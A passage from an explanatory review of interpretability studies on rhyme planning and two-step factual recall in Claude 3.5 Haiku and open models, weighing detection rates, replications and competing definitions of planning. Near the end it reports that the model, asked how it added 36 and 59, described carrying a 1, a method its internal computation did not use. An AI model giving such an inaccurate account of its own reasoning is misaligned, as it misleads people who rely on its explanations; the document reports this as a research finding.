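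The paper doesn't give the number of cases behind the 70% figure. The figure can't be an exact share of 25 poems, because 70% of 25 is 17.5. It is probably 35 successes in 50 trials, with two words in each of 25 poems, but it could also be 17 or 18 out of 25, rounded. If there were 50 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 82%, and it should be somewhat wider because two trials on the same poem aren't fully independent.

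It is also unclear how strict the count was. One of the listed successes for "rabbit" is the line "Soft and slow like a timid hare," which ends in a near-synonym rather than the injected word. If other near misses counted as successes, the rate for exact matches would be below 70%.

Even an exact count would measure how often the model follows an injected plan, not how often it forms its own. An injected "green" could work on a poem where the model would otherwise have improvised. Failed injections don't measure how often the model improvises either, because a feature from another poem may be too weak to change the line, or may not fit the line's subject, even if the model had a plan of its own.

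The test supports the narrower prevalence claim that, on poems like those in the sample, Claude 3.5 Haiku writes towards an injected word more often than not. This shows that the model can use a planned word in poems other than the carrot couplet. The study gives little information about where the 25 poems came from, though, so it is hard to say which other poems are like them.

### The poems without a visible plan

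Lindsey and colleagues write in a short note that they found planned-word features in "about half of the poems we investigated", the only figure that bears directly on how often the model forms a plan. They don't say how many poems they investigated or how they chose them. If they found the features in 5 poems out of 10, the 95% confidence interval would run from 19% to 81%, and with 50 out of 100 it would run from 40% to 60%. Both intervals assume that the poems were a random sample.

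The note offers two explanations for the other half of the lines. The CLT may not have captured features for the planned words, or the model may not always plan. The first would mean that planning is more common than it looks, and the second that the model improvised some of these lines. The note doesn't establish which is right, or how much each contributes.

"About half" is therefore a detection rate, the share of examined prompts on which a method finds a mechanism. If the model plans on a share $p$ of poems, the detection rate $d$ is

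$$d = ps + (1-p)f$$

Here $s$ is the chance of finding planned-word features when the model does plan, and $f$ is the chance of finding features that look like a plan when it doesn't. If $f = 0$, a detection rate of 50% could mean either that the model plans on half of the poems and the method detects every case, or that the model plans on all of them and the method detects half.

False positives would lower the estimate. Features for a likely last word might be active because of the poem's subject, as with the carrot and the rabbit, rather than because the model planned to use it. The researchers showed by intervention that the features mattered in the carrot poem, but they don't say in the note that they did the same for every poem in the "about half". If the method caught every plan but also found such features in 30% of unplanned poems, a detection rate of 50% would mean that the model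 planned in only 29% of poems.

The 70% figure can't fill this gap. But if both rates held for the same set of poems, some of the successful injections must have been on poems where the method found no plan, since 70% is more than half. On those poems, either the method missed the model's own plan, or the model could follow an injected plan without having made one itself.

There is a reasonable argument that planning should be common. In the Latent Space interview, Ameisen suggests that models learn to plan while training to predict ordinary text, because a line that will end in "rabbit" probably starts by setting up something about a rabbit. He offered to bet $100 that a model that plans rhymes after its final training already did so before fine-tuning. This is a reason to expect planning wherever guessing the last word helps to predict the earlier ones, but it doesn't show how often guessing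 helps, or how often models plan when it does.

The study gives no detection rate for backward planning. The graph of an intermediate word covers one word in one poem. The rewritten lines in the 25-poem test show that an injected word can change the wording before it in other poems, but not how often the model's own plans do so. Backward planning is therefore less secure than forward planning as a general claim, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* later found forward planning but no strong backward planning in larger Qwen-3 models. The claim that the plan is stored at the newline is also based on a detailed test of one poem, so it is unclear whether Claude 3.5 Haiku usually stores its rhymes there.

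## Later tests of rhyme planning on more poems and other models

Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outside researchers can't repeat the carrot experiment on that model. Six papers published between August 2025 and September 2026 instead tested for rhyme planning in open models, whose weights anyone can download. They provide considerable evidence about which models plan, but much less about how often any one model does. Their definitions of planning also differ, which accounts for much of their disagreement.

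### The carrot couplet in a smaller model

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) tested the carrot prompt on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Gemma replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." "Habit" was also one of the two words Claude 3.5 Haiku had held as candidates, so someone who saw only the outputs might have guessed that the two models worked in the same way.

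To find out, the researchers needed a rule for telling planning from improvisation. Theirs applies to features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that, like transcoders, break a layer's activity into more readable parts. A feature has to meet two conditions:

- **Future-token encoding:** the tokens that the feature most strongly promotes include one that the model will write later.
- **Precursor influence:** subtracting the feature at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token on the way to the later one, and removes the later one from the output.

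A feature that meets both conditions counts as planning. A feature that affects the later token only at the position just before that token counts as improvisation. The researchers label a case "can't say" if the later token already appears in the prompt or if the intervention turns the output into nonsense.

Testing every feature at every position in a 100-token text would take about 40 million interventions, so the researchers first narrowed the search to the features that mattered for each next token. On the carrot prompt, they found no feature that met both conditions at any point in the line. The circuit for "habit" combined features for sounds with features for compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features that promote "habit" had an effect only at the last token. Their working hypothesis is that Gemma-2-2B improvised.

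This result also comes from one poem, and it depends on the search having been good enough to find a plan if there was one. For a larger sample, the team ran the same procedure on 60 short Python exercises that the model could solve. In one exercise, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which Python calls item 1. The model wrote a comma that made sense only if it was going to specify which item to sort by. When the researchers suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed.

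The procedure classified 24 of the 60 exercises, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. This is the closest any of the six papers comes to a prevalence estimate. The model planned in 54% of the classified exercises, but the rate across all 60 could be anywhere from 22%, if it improvised in the other 36, to 82%, if it planned in all of them. The model also switched between planning and improvisation within a single exercise, sometimes from one token to the next, so counting tokens would give a different figure.

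Nainani and colleagues also tested the base version of the model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning exercises. It did often plan, but sometimes towards the wrong token. At least for code, this fits Ameisen's view that models learn to plan before fine-tuning.

### Redirecting the rhyme from the first line

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, ran a much broader test on 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 1,050 first lines, 105 for each of ten rhyme families such as "-ight" and "-ing". They used 85 lines from each family to work out how to steer a model from one rhyme to another and kept 20 for testing. The steering vector is a difference between averages:

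$$s = m\,(\bar{x}_{2} - \bar{x}_{1})$$

Here $\bar{x}_{1}$ is the model's average activity at a chosen layer and token for lines that end in the original rhyme, $\bar{x}_{2}$ is the same average for the new rhyme, and $m$ is a multiplier set to 1.5. The researchers added $s$ at a single token near the end of the first line and let the model write the second line. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

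Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Most models produced the target rhyme about as often as they produced the correct rhyme without steering, and only the models that were worst at rhyming produced it much less often. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is a universal mechanism, present in models with one billion parameters or more.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, who also worked on the original study, tested the same idea with attribution graphs. They used five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6B to 14B parameters, and 985 first lines written by a larger Qwen model on 43 topics. The 14B model found an exact rhyme for about 60% of those lines. For each model, they then computed graphs for up to 100 of the couplets that rhymed.

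The graphs for the larger models showed a common process. The model starts the second line with little sign of a plan. Towards the end of the line, features that detect the approaching line ending cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line. It retrieves features for a sound from there, such as "rhymes with -ayed", which make a rhyming word more likely. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the sound features at the end of the first line and strengthened those from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time.

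Both studies show that activity at the end of the first line determines the rhyme several words later. This is limited evidence of planning, because a model that improvises must also get the rhyme sound from the first line. If researchers change how the sound is represented there, that model's rhyme will change too. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, the features stood for particular words, "rabbit" and "habit", which an improvising model would not need to represent so early.

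If redirecting the rhyme sound is enough to count as forward planning, almost any model that can rhyme will pass the test. This may partly explain why Maar and colleagues found that their planning scores rose and fell with rhyming ability.

There is less evidence that models plan for particular words. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two models between "light" and "night", which share a sound, and drew 500 samples for a single prompt. Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge in larger models. Hanna and Ameisen found features for a specific upcoming word in only a small minority of couplets, often where the rhyme needed a short set phrase such as "in the night".

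### Whether the earlier words prepare for the rhyme

Backward planning separates the two strategies better, since a model that improvises hasn't yet chosen a rhyme to write towards. Maar and colleagues tested for it by taking second lines that a model had written, removing the last word, and asking the model to finish them without seeing the first line. One such line was "And stood for years, enduring every trick", which followed a line ending in "brick". If the model still tends to write "trick" without seeing "brick", the earlier words in the second line must favour that ending.

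In all 23 models, the original rhyme family reappeared more often than expected by chance. Lines written under steering favoured the new rhyme about as much as ordinary lines favoured theirs. Subject matter could explain some of this. A poem whose first line ends in "night" is likely to be about darkness or stars, so its second line may be more likely to end in "light" even if the model isn't planning. This is less of a concern for the steered lines because they follow first lines written for a different rhyme, but the steering vector might also introduce some subject matter.

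In a different test, Hanna and Ameisen took second lines written with and without steering, removed the last word from each, and had the steered model complete both. The model produced the new rhyme equally often in both cases. In the 8B and 14B models, steering had changed the line's wording more than random sampling did, but the new wording did not make the new rhyme more likely. They conclude that the models lacked strong backward planning.

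These two findings are compatible. The first test measures whether the wording helps at all when nothing else points to the rhyme. The second keeps the steering on, and the steering might be strong enough to hide a small contribution from the wording. In Qwen-3, then, the earlier words may contribute slightly to the rhyme without the model building a line around a chosen word as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit".

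Hanna and Ameisen used the rarer features for specific words to steer continuations of short children's stories, to see whether these features could do more. They counted how often the model wrote the target word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding phrase to fit the word, as in "had a recurring dream". Even the 14B model did all three in only about 10% of cases.

The same models plan more clearly in a simpler task. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". The 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a". When the researchers suppressed features for words like "accountant", the larger models became less likely to write "an". Hanna and Ameisen think that models acquire such abilities piecemeal, depending on their capacity and on how much a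 task matters in training. A rate measured on "a" and "an" therefore can't be used as the rate for couplets, even in the same model.

Maar and colleagues also steered the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models, and ran a smaller test with verbs. In one example, they told Gemma3 27B that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, and had it complete "Now there". Steering from "are 3" towards "is 1" produced "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. Across the ten test questions with the answer 3, the averages were only about 9% for each, so the effect on the published example was real but far from typical. If that example was one of the ten and all ten counted equally, it contributed 9.3 points of the 9.4% average for "is".

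### Information at the newline that the model may not use

The original position test placed Claude 3.5 Haiku's plan at the newline between the two lines. When Maar and colleagues steered at the newline instead of the last word, they saw a clear effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined this difference in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the rhyming word from a model's activity at one position, on 1,000 couplets and tested them on another 200. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe at the newline did clearly better than one at the first word of the second line. Within Gemma-3, the largest gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model.

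But a model may not use the information that a probe finds. The newline comes right after the rhyme word, or after the comma that follows it, so its activity may contain a trace of the rhyme that the model doesn't use later. To test this, Ma and Rui ran pairs of prompts that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They used activation patching, copying the activity at one position from one run into the other, and counted how often the second line then rhymed with the other prompt's word. They drew 20 samples for each of five pairs.

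| Model | New rhyme after copying the last word's activity | New rhyme after copying the newline's activity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only model with a substantial effect at the newline. In the other 13 models, the rate was 7% or lower, although the probes had also found rhyme information at the newline in the largest Qwen and Llama models. In Gemma-3-27B, the position that controls the rhyme shifts from the last word to the newline around layer 30 of 62, and five attention heads account for most of the transfer.

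Hanna and Ameisen found a similar mismatch in stories. Probes could often predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence, but copying the activity from another prompt made the model introduce that prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases. Relying on probes alone would therefore overstate how common planning is.

The Gemma-3-27B result is important because it shows rhyme information at the newline in a model that Anthropic didn't build, using a method that needs no transcoder. The rate across poems is still imprecise, since the share of redirected lines at the most effective single layer ranged from 40% to 90% across the five pairs. The result also concerns the rhyme's sound, so it doesn't show that the model had already chosen a word.

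### A replication and its revision

In April 2026, Éric Jacopin's *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* reported an independent replication of the position test in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Jacopin, the sole author of both papers, revised his claim that September in *Planning or Improvisation?*, which reuses some of the same data and reaches a different conclusion.

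The April experiment used a four-line poem with its last word missing. The third line ended in "about", and the fourth read "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected a feature for "around", at one token position at a time. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.000005% except when the intervention was at the final token of the prompt, where it jumped to 46%.

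The graph had a single sharp peak, like Anthropic's, and the paper called its location the planning site. But the peak was at the final token, right next to the missing word, so it is compatible with improvisation. A note added in July says that the paper replicates only the finding that one position matters, since the newline has no effect on the rhyme in these models.

A table in the April paper also compares unlike quantities. It gives "steering success" as 70% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 52.2% for Gemma and 77.7% for Llama. The first figure is a success rate over a sample of 25 poems. The other two are each the probability of the injected word on a single prompt, so they measure how strongly steering affected one poem and don't show how many poems it would work on. The Gemma figure is also the best result from 264 combinations.

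The September paper separately tests the three parts of the original result: whether one position matters, whether that position is the newline, and whether features for the planned word are active there. Jacopin used seven combinations of model and transcoder, covering four models with 0.6B to 2.6B parameters. In six combinations, the intervention worked only at the final token of the prompt, and in the seventh only at the token before it. He also reanalysed 444 pairings of a prompt with an injected feature. The injection had a detectable effect in 247 of them, and in every one of those the effect peaked at the final token.

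The first part of the result therefore held up, but it is less informative than it looked. Random features also had their greatest effect at the final token, so a peak there mostly shows where any intervention has the most effect. The injected word became likely enough to change what the model wrote in only two of the seven combinations, with probabilities of 48% and 85%. In the other five, its probability stayed below 1%.

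For the third part, Jacopin checked every active feature at the newlines and counted those that promote the upcoming rhyme. These features were not meaningfully more concentrated at the newlines than in the middle of a line. In one Gemma combination, they made up 0% of the active features at the newlines and 0.28% of those in the middle of a line.

### Giving the model a whole line to write

A prompt with one missing word leaves a model almost nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore ended the prompt at the newline after the third line, intervened there, and let the model write the whole fourth line. He did this with four combinations and collected 8,640 lines, including unsteered ones for comparison.

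The intervention strongly affected the start of the line instead of the rhyme at the end. In one combination with Gemma 2 2B, the injected "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 samples, compared with none of 720 without steering. A typical line was "Around the town, she went about," which still ended in the original rhyme.

By the measure Jacopin fixed in advance, lines ending in the injected rhyme group rose from 21 to 38 of 720 in this combination. However, some of these lines contained the injected word again, or opened with "around" and ended in a word like the injected one. When he excluded every line that contained the injected word, the count was 17 without steering and 0 with it. He chose this stricter count after seeing the data, but none of his six ways of counting gave good evidence that steering had redirected a rhyme. The other three combinations showed almost no change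 by any of the six.

The experiment was large enough to detect a redirection rate as low as about 1% to 6%, depending on the combination, so it would have clearly shown an effect as large as the 70% that Lindsey and colleagues reported. But the two experiments injected different kinds of features. Attribution graphs were not available for these open transcoders, so Jacopin searched for features by the words they promote. That method tends to find features that make a model say a word immediately, and may miss those that represent a word for later use.

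His last test avoids this problem because it uses no features. He took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, where they had different rhymes. He then replaced one poem's activity at the newline, in every layer, with the other's. In Gemma 2 2B, the fourth line took on the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the replacement. Chance could easily produce that difference, and the test could have detected a rate as low as 1.4%.

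The activity at the newline differed between the two poems in each pair, so it carried some information about the rhyme word. But that information had little or no effect on the rhyme the model wrote, as in most of the models Ma and Rui tested.

An earlier version of the September paper concluded that the models improvise. After reviewers objected, Jacopin changed the verdict on the newline and the plan to "not recovered" and stated that the paper refutes nothing. The new wording fits the evidence, because the replacement test rules out a strong effect at the newline only for the poems he tried in one model. The test doesn't rule out a plan stored elsewhere, and it has no bearing on whether Claude 3.5 Haiku planned "rabbit".

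### One model, three verdicts

Three of the studies tested Qwen3-14B and came to different conclusions about it.

| Study | What counts as evidence of planning | Result for Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Steering at the end of the first line changes the rhyme, and the second line's wording favours the rhyme | Planning |
| Hanna and Ameisen | An internal representation causes a later word or concept, and also causes wording that prepares for it | Forward planning, but no strong backward planning in couplets |
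| Ma and Rui | Replacing the activity at the newline changes the rhyme | Almost no effect at the newline (7%) |

Since the model is the same, the disagreement must come from the definitions and tests. These also affect any count of models that plan. By the first standard, 23 of 23 models plan, and by the third, 1 of 14 has an active planning site at the newline. Neither sample is representative of language models in general.

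A count of poems would depend on the definition in the same way. Suppose researchers took a thousand couplets from one model and counted those in which information about the sound of the first line controls the rhyme. The count would probably be close to the number of couplets that rhyme. It would be lower if they required the model to represent a particular word before reaching the end of the line, and lower still if that word also had to influence the words before it. All three counts could be correct, and a journalist could report any of them as the share of poems that the model plans.

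Nainani and colleagues' rule is also strict in that suppressing the planned word at the position under test must change the very next token. A plan that changes only later tokens would fail at that position, though it might pass at a later one. The rule also compares individual tokens, so it is better suited to finding a plan for "habit" than a plan for any word that rhymes with "it".

The carrot poem meets even the strictest of the three standards for counting poems. None of the open-model studies traced a couplet in which a word planned at the newline met that standard.

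### Scale, transcoders or improvisation

Scale is one possible reason why the smaller models didn't behave like Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning grew stronger as Qwen-3 models got larger, and in the Gemma-3 family the newline had an effect only at 27B. Jacopin estimates that his models are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they may be too small.

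But size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-70B showed almost no effect at the newline, while the much smaller Gemma2 9B responded to steering there. Something about the Gemma models' architecture or training may also matter, but Ma and Rui leave open what it is.

Tests could also miss a plan because the transcoders are poor. The open transcoders that Jacopin used have between ten and two thousand times fewer features than Anthropic's. The strength of his results varied by more than six orders of magnitude across combinations of model and transcoder, and it varied more with the transcoder than with the model. In one Qwen combination, injecting a different feature raised the increase in probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. With that much variation, failing to find a plan through one transcoder is weak evidence that there is none. Poor transcoders can't explain the results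 from activation patching, which doesn't use them, but those results come from small sets of prompts.

The simplest explanation is that many small models improvise their rhymes. The evidence is strongest for Gemma 2 2B, where two teams using different methods found no plan, one on the carrot couplet and the other on four-line poems. Jacopin still treats improvisation as an inference from the absence of other evidence. Improvisation is also compatible with the argument from scale, since a model might improvise because it lacks the capacity for anything more elaborate.

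None of these explanations weakens the existence claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku. The results count against the claim that language models in general choose a rhyme word before starting a line. They also give some support to the original finding, since at least one model from another company uses a rhyme stored at the newline.

The six papers add thousands of couplets from other models but no new poems from Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the only direct figure for that model is still the original study's detection rate of "about half". The 67% for Gemma-3-27B can't replace it, because it measures how often an intervention succeeded in another model on five pairs of prompts. The trend with model size can't be used to estimate the rate either, because a 27B model and a 70B model gave opposite results at the newline.

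## Dallas, Texas, Austin: two-step recall in one prompt and in large test sets

Factual recall is easier to score than planning in couplets, because a factual question has a known answer and a couplet has no single correct ending. Researchers can therefore test a mechanism for factual recall on thousands of similar questions. In the introductory example from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", which it gives a probability of 98%.

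A person would probably answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A model could do the same, or Dallas and Austin could have appeared together so often in its training data that it goes straight from Dallas to Austin.

### Two paths to "Austin"

In the attribution graph, the features for "Dallas", and to a lesser extent those for "state", activate a group of Texas features. Each of these represents something more specific than Texas in general, and the researchers grouped them because together they seemed to represent Texas. Meanwhile, the features for "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The two groups then jointly promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from the Dallas features directly to features that promote "Austin".

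To test the graph, the researchers suppressed each group of features in the original model by setting it to minus two times its normal activity. Suppressing the Dallas features made the Texas features inactive, and the model named other state capitals, mainly Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). Suppressing the capitals group left the model favouring a word that was still connected with Texas but no longer a capital. Suppressing the Texas group cut the probability of "Austin" from 98% to 6%.

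They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and added features for other places, taken from similar prompts about Oakland, Savannah, Vancouver, Shanghai and Thessaloniki.

| Features added in place of Texas | Strength | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
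| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The model gave the matching capital after every swap, which is strong evidence that an intermediate place can determine the answer. But the three places that aren't US states had to be swapped in at four times the strength. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the mechanism active on this prompt. The swaps therefore don't show that the model handles provinces, countries and empires the same way as states in ordinary questions.

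### A question of degree

The shortcut makes it harder to say whether the model reasons in two steps, even for this one prompt. The path through Texas could supply most of the push towards "Austin" or only a small part of it, and a simplified diagram would show the same arrows either way.

The interventions don't show how much each path contributes. Setting the Texas features to minus two times their normal activity removes their support for "Austin" and also makes them suppress it, so the fall to 6% may exaggerate how much the answer normally depends on them. Setting them to zero would be a more direct test. If the model still answered "Austin", the two-step path would be real but unnecessary on this prompt.

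The Dallas prompt raises three separate questions: whether the model represents Texas, whether that representation affects the answer, and whether the answer would change without it. The answer to the first two is yes, and the third remains open. To support the paper's statement that the model "routinely" uses intermediate steps, a researcher has to choose one of these questions before counting cases and decide how large an effect is large enough.

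### The same circuit in Gemma-2-2B

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the small Google model that seemed to improvise its rhyme in the carrot couplet. Using a CLT with 2.5 million features, they found Texas features in the Dallas graph and California features in the Oakland graph. They multiplied the activity of the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10. The model's most likely answer changed from "Austin" (44%) to "Sacramento" (30%), and "Austin" fell to 9%.

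The swap had the predicted effect, but the effect was weaker than in Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though the intervention was stronger. The chart of these results gives the prompt as "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", which differs from the wording in the text. If the chart is right, the features also controlled the answer to a rephrased question.

The reproduction makes it unlikely that the Texas step is specific to Claude or to the CLT that Anthropic trained for it. It is less independent than a replication by a separate team, since Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen worked on both studies and the method is largely the same. Because the team reused prompts that had already worked, the reproduction gives almost no evidence of how often either model takes this route. The Dallas graph has become a standard demonstration, and *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*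 grew out of a manual analysis of it. Hanna and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to combine the circuits for many inputs into one account of a task.

### How often the intermediate step appears

Researchers had been measuring two-step recall across many facts for about a year before the Dallas study. They call the intermediate answer, such as Texas, the bridge entity. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence of two-step recall in three LLaMA-2 models, using 45,595 prompts of 52 types. They measured changes inside the models, whether or not the final answers were correct.

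One of their prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They ran two tests on each prompt:

- **First step:** They replaced "Superstition" with another song, such as "Thriller", and checked whether the original prompt gave a stronger internal signal for Stevie Wonder's name.
- **Second step:** They nudged the model's activity to strengthen that signal, and checked whether its predictions became more like those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

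A model that did neither step would pass each test half the time by chance, and both tests a quarter of the time. At the best layer, the models passed the first test on 71% to 78% of prompts and the second on 61% to 65%. They passed both on about 40%.

That 40% is a detection rate with a high rate of false positives. Suppose that prompts with real two-step recall always pass both tests and all other prompts pass both a quarter of the time. The formula for detection rates from the rhyming case then gives

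$$0.40 = p + (1-p)\times 0.25$$

so $p$ would be only 20%. The true rate could be higher, because the tests look for one particular pathway at one layer at a time, and Yang and colleagues say that their results may be a lower bound.

The pass rate also varied widely between types of fact. For questions about the national anthem of a country identified by its leader, the models passed both tests on 66% to 82% of prompts when the researchers varied the named person. Other types gave almost no evidence of two-step recall. According to the paper's summary, up to 23% of types showed strong evidence, with the pathway used in more than 80% of cases. But the threshold for passing both tests was 64% (80% × 80%), so a reader who took the summary literally would overestimate the rate even for the best types.

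A model can also represent the bridge entity and still give the wrong answer. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, built a set of 82,020 two-step questions and tried to remove those a model could answer by a shortcut. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they also tested "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If a model answered "Yoko Ono" to either, they dropped the question for that model, which removed 10% to 14% of the questions. The same filter would have dropped the Dallas prompt if Claude 3.5 Haiku had completed "the capital of Dallas is" with "Austin", which seems quite possible given the shortcut in its graph.

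From the remaining questions, they selected some that each model answered correctly and some that it got wrong even though it could recall each fact separately. They copied the model's activity at the word "Imagine", where the first step ends, into another prompt to have the model describe what that activity represented. If John Lennon appeared in the description, they counted the bridge entity as present.

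| Model | Bridge entity found, correct answers | Bridge entity found, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 41% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 48% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% | 46% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% |

In several models, the bridge entity was about as easy to find when the answer was wrong as when it was right, so counting bridge entities is a poor substitute for counting successful two-step answers. These percentages also aren't rates for the whole set of questions, because the researchers limited the number of examples for each type of bridge entity.

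Biran and colleagues propose that many wrong answers occur because the first step finishes too late. If the model identifies John Lennon only in a late layer, the layers after it may not store the fact about his wife. To test this, they copied activity from later layers back into earlier ones, so that more layers could process it. This corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers, but only with the best choice of layers for each question, so the figure is an estimate of how many were fixable in principle.

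The sequence in the Dallas graph may not extend to longer chains. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used a similar decoding method on questions with two to four steps. On two-step questions, the bridge entity became readable in Llama 3 8B at layer 4.6 on average and the final answer at layer 10.1, as expected. On four-step questions, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. They propose that the model recalls many related facts early and selects among them later. But as with the rhyme probes, the model may not use what researchers can decode, so the order in which entities become readable doesn't fully reveal the order of computation.

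### How often the answer is right

Counting correct answers is simpler and works for models whose weights are secret, but it can't show how the model reached those answers. Liu and colleagues also report that when Llama 3 8B knew every fact a question required, it answered 59% of two-step questions correctly and 41% of both three-step and four-step questions. For GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, the figures were 44%, 27% and 19%. Some of these correct answers may have come from shortcuts.

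Stricter tests leave out questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training. On these tests, the best models combined the two facts about 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but 5% of the time when it was a year. The bridge entity in the Dallas question is a US state, so its difficulty is probably closer to that of the country questions.

Another way to exclude shortcuts is to teach a model invented facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) did this with Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. In the first version of their paper, they reported that the models could combine two invented facts that appeared together in training or in the prompt, but would "completely fail" when they had learned the facts separately. They called this the two-hop curse. The current version, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), is more positive and describes models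 as "undeniably capable" of two-step reasoning without writing out the steps. After learning the invented fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often combine it with a real fact it already knew and say who created Kevin's favourite language. One clean success was enough to establish that models have this ability, and the earlier failures still show that it depends heavily on how a model learned the facts.

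Putting the facts in the prompt doesn't always make the task easy either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, then gave them seven short sentences: three giving a person's birth year, three each saying that two people were born in the same year, and a question. The best models scored about 50%, compared with 33% for random guessing, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. Gemma-2-2B's success on Dallas therefore doesn't imply that a model of its size can chain any two facts it has available.

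Larger recent models do much better. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and the older GPT-4 got 9.7% and 3.9%. For the two newer models, the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which seems to give a model more room to compute. Without the added numbers, Gemini 3 Pro's two-step score was 46% and Opus 4's was 17%.

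The choice of facts also mattered. On a subset that Greenblatt expected to be better known, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. A single question can be even more misleading. When asked for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% of the time, but it scored only 36% on a set of similar questions. Claude Opus 4.5 failed the Euler question in all 128 attempts, yet answered 7.3% of the similar questions correctly.

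By September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reported another large improvement, this time over GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol did badly on all the highlighted problems, so they show that Astra can solve some problems that Sol usually can't, but they would exaggerate the difference between the two models on a random set of problems.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the Dallas case, scored very low on Greenblatt's two-step questions, so its success on Dallas is a poor guide to how it handles two-step questions in general. The low score doesn't cast doubt on the Texas step, because the test deliberately avoids familiar combinations and often uses numbers as the intermediate answers.

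Two-step recall could still be common on questions about cities and capitals. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the intermediate place on all six of their prompts. If those prompts were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for how often such features appear would start at about 54%. But the researchers picked the prompts by hand, and they used only the Dallas prompt to test whether the intermediate place controlled the answer.

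## Addition, translation and refusal: cases where the authors counted across many inputs

In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues looked for the intermediate place on six prompts of their own. In four other cases, they took features from a few prompts and checked them on much larger sets of up to 10,000 inputs, which gives those cases some breadth. But most of the counts measure how often a feature is active, and an active feature may contribute very little to the answer.

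### Adding 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=", the graph shows it working out the rough size of the answer and its last digit in parallel. On the approximate path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. On the last-digit path, a "6 plus 9" feature responds to the final digits of the two numbers and activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described carrying a 1, but neither path does this.

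Interventions on this sum mostly fit the graph. When the Anthropic team suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if adding two numbers that end in 9. The tens digit stayed the same, so the approximate path seemed intact. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

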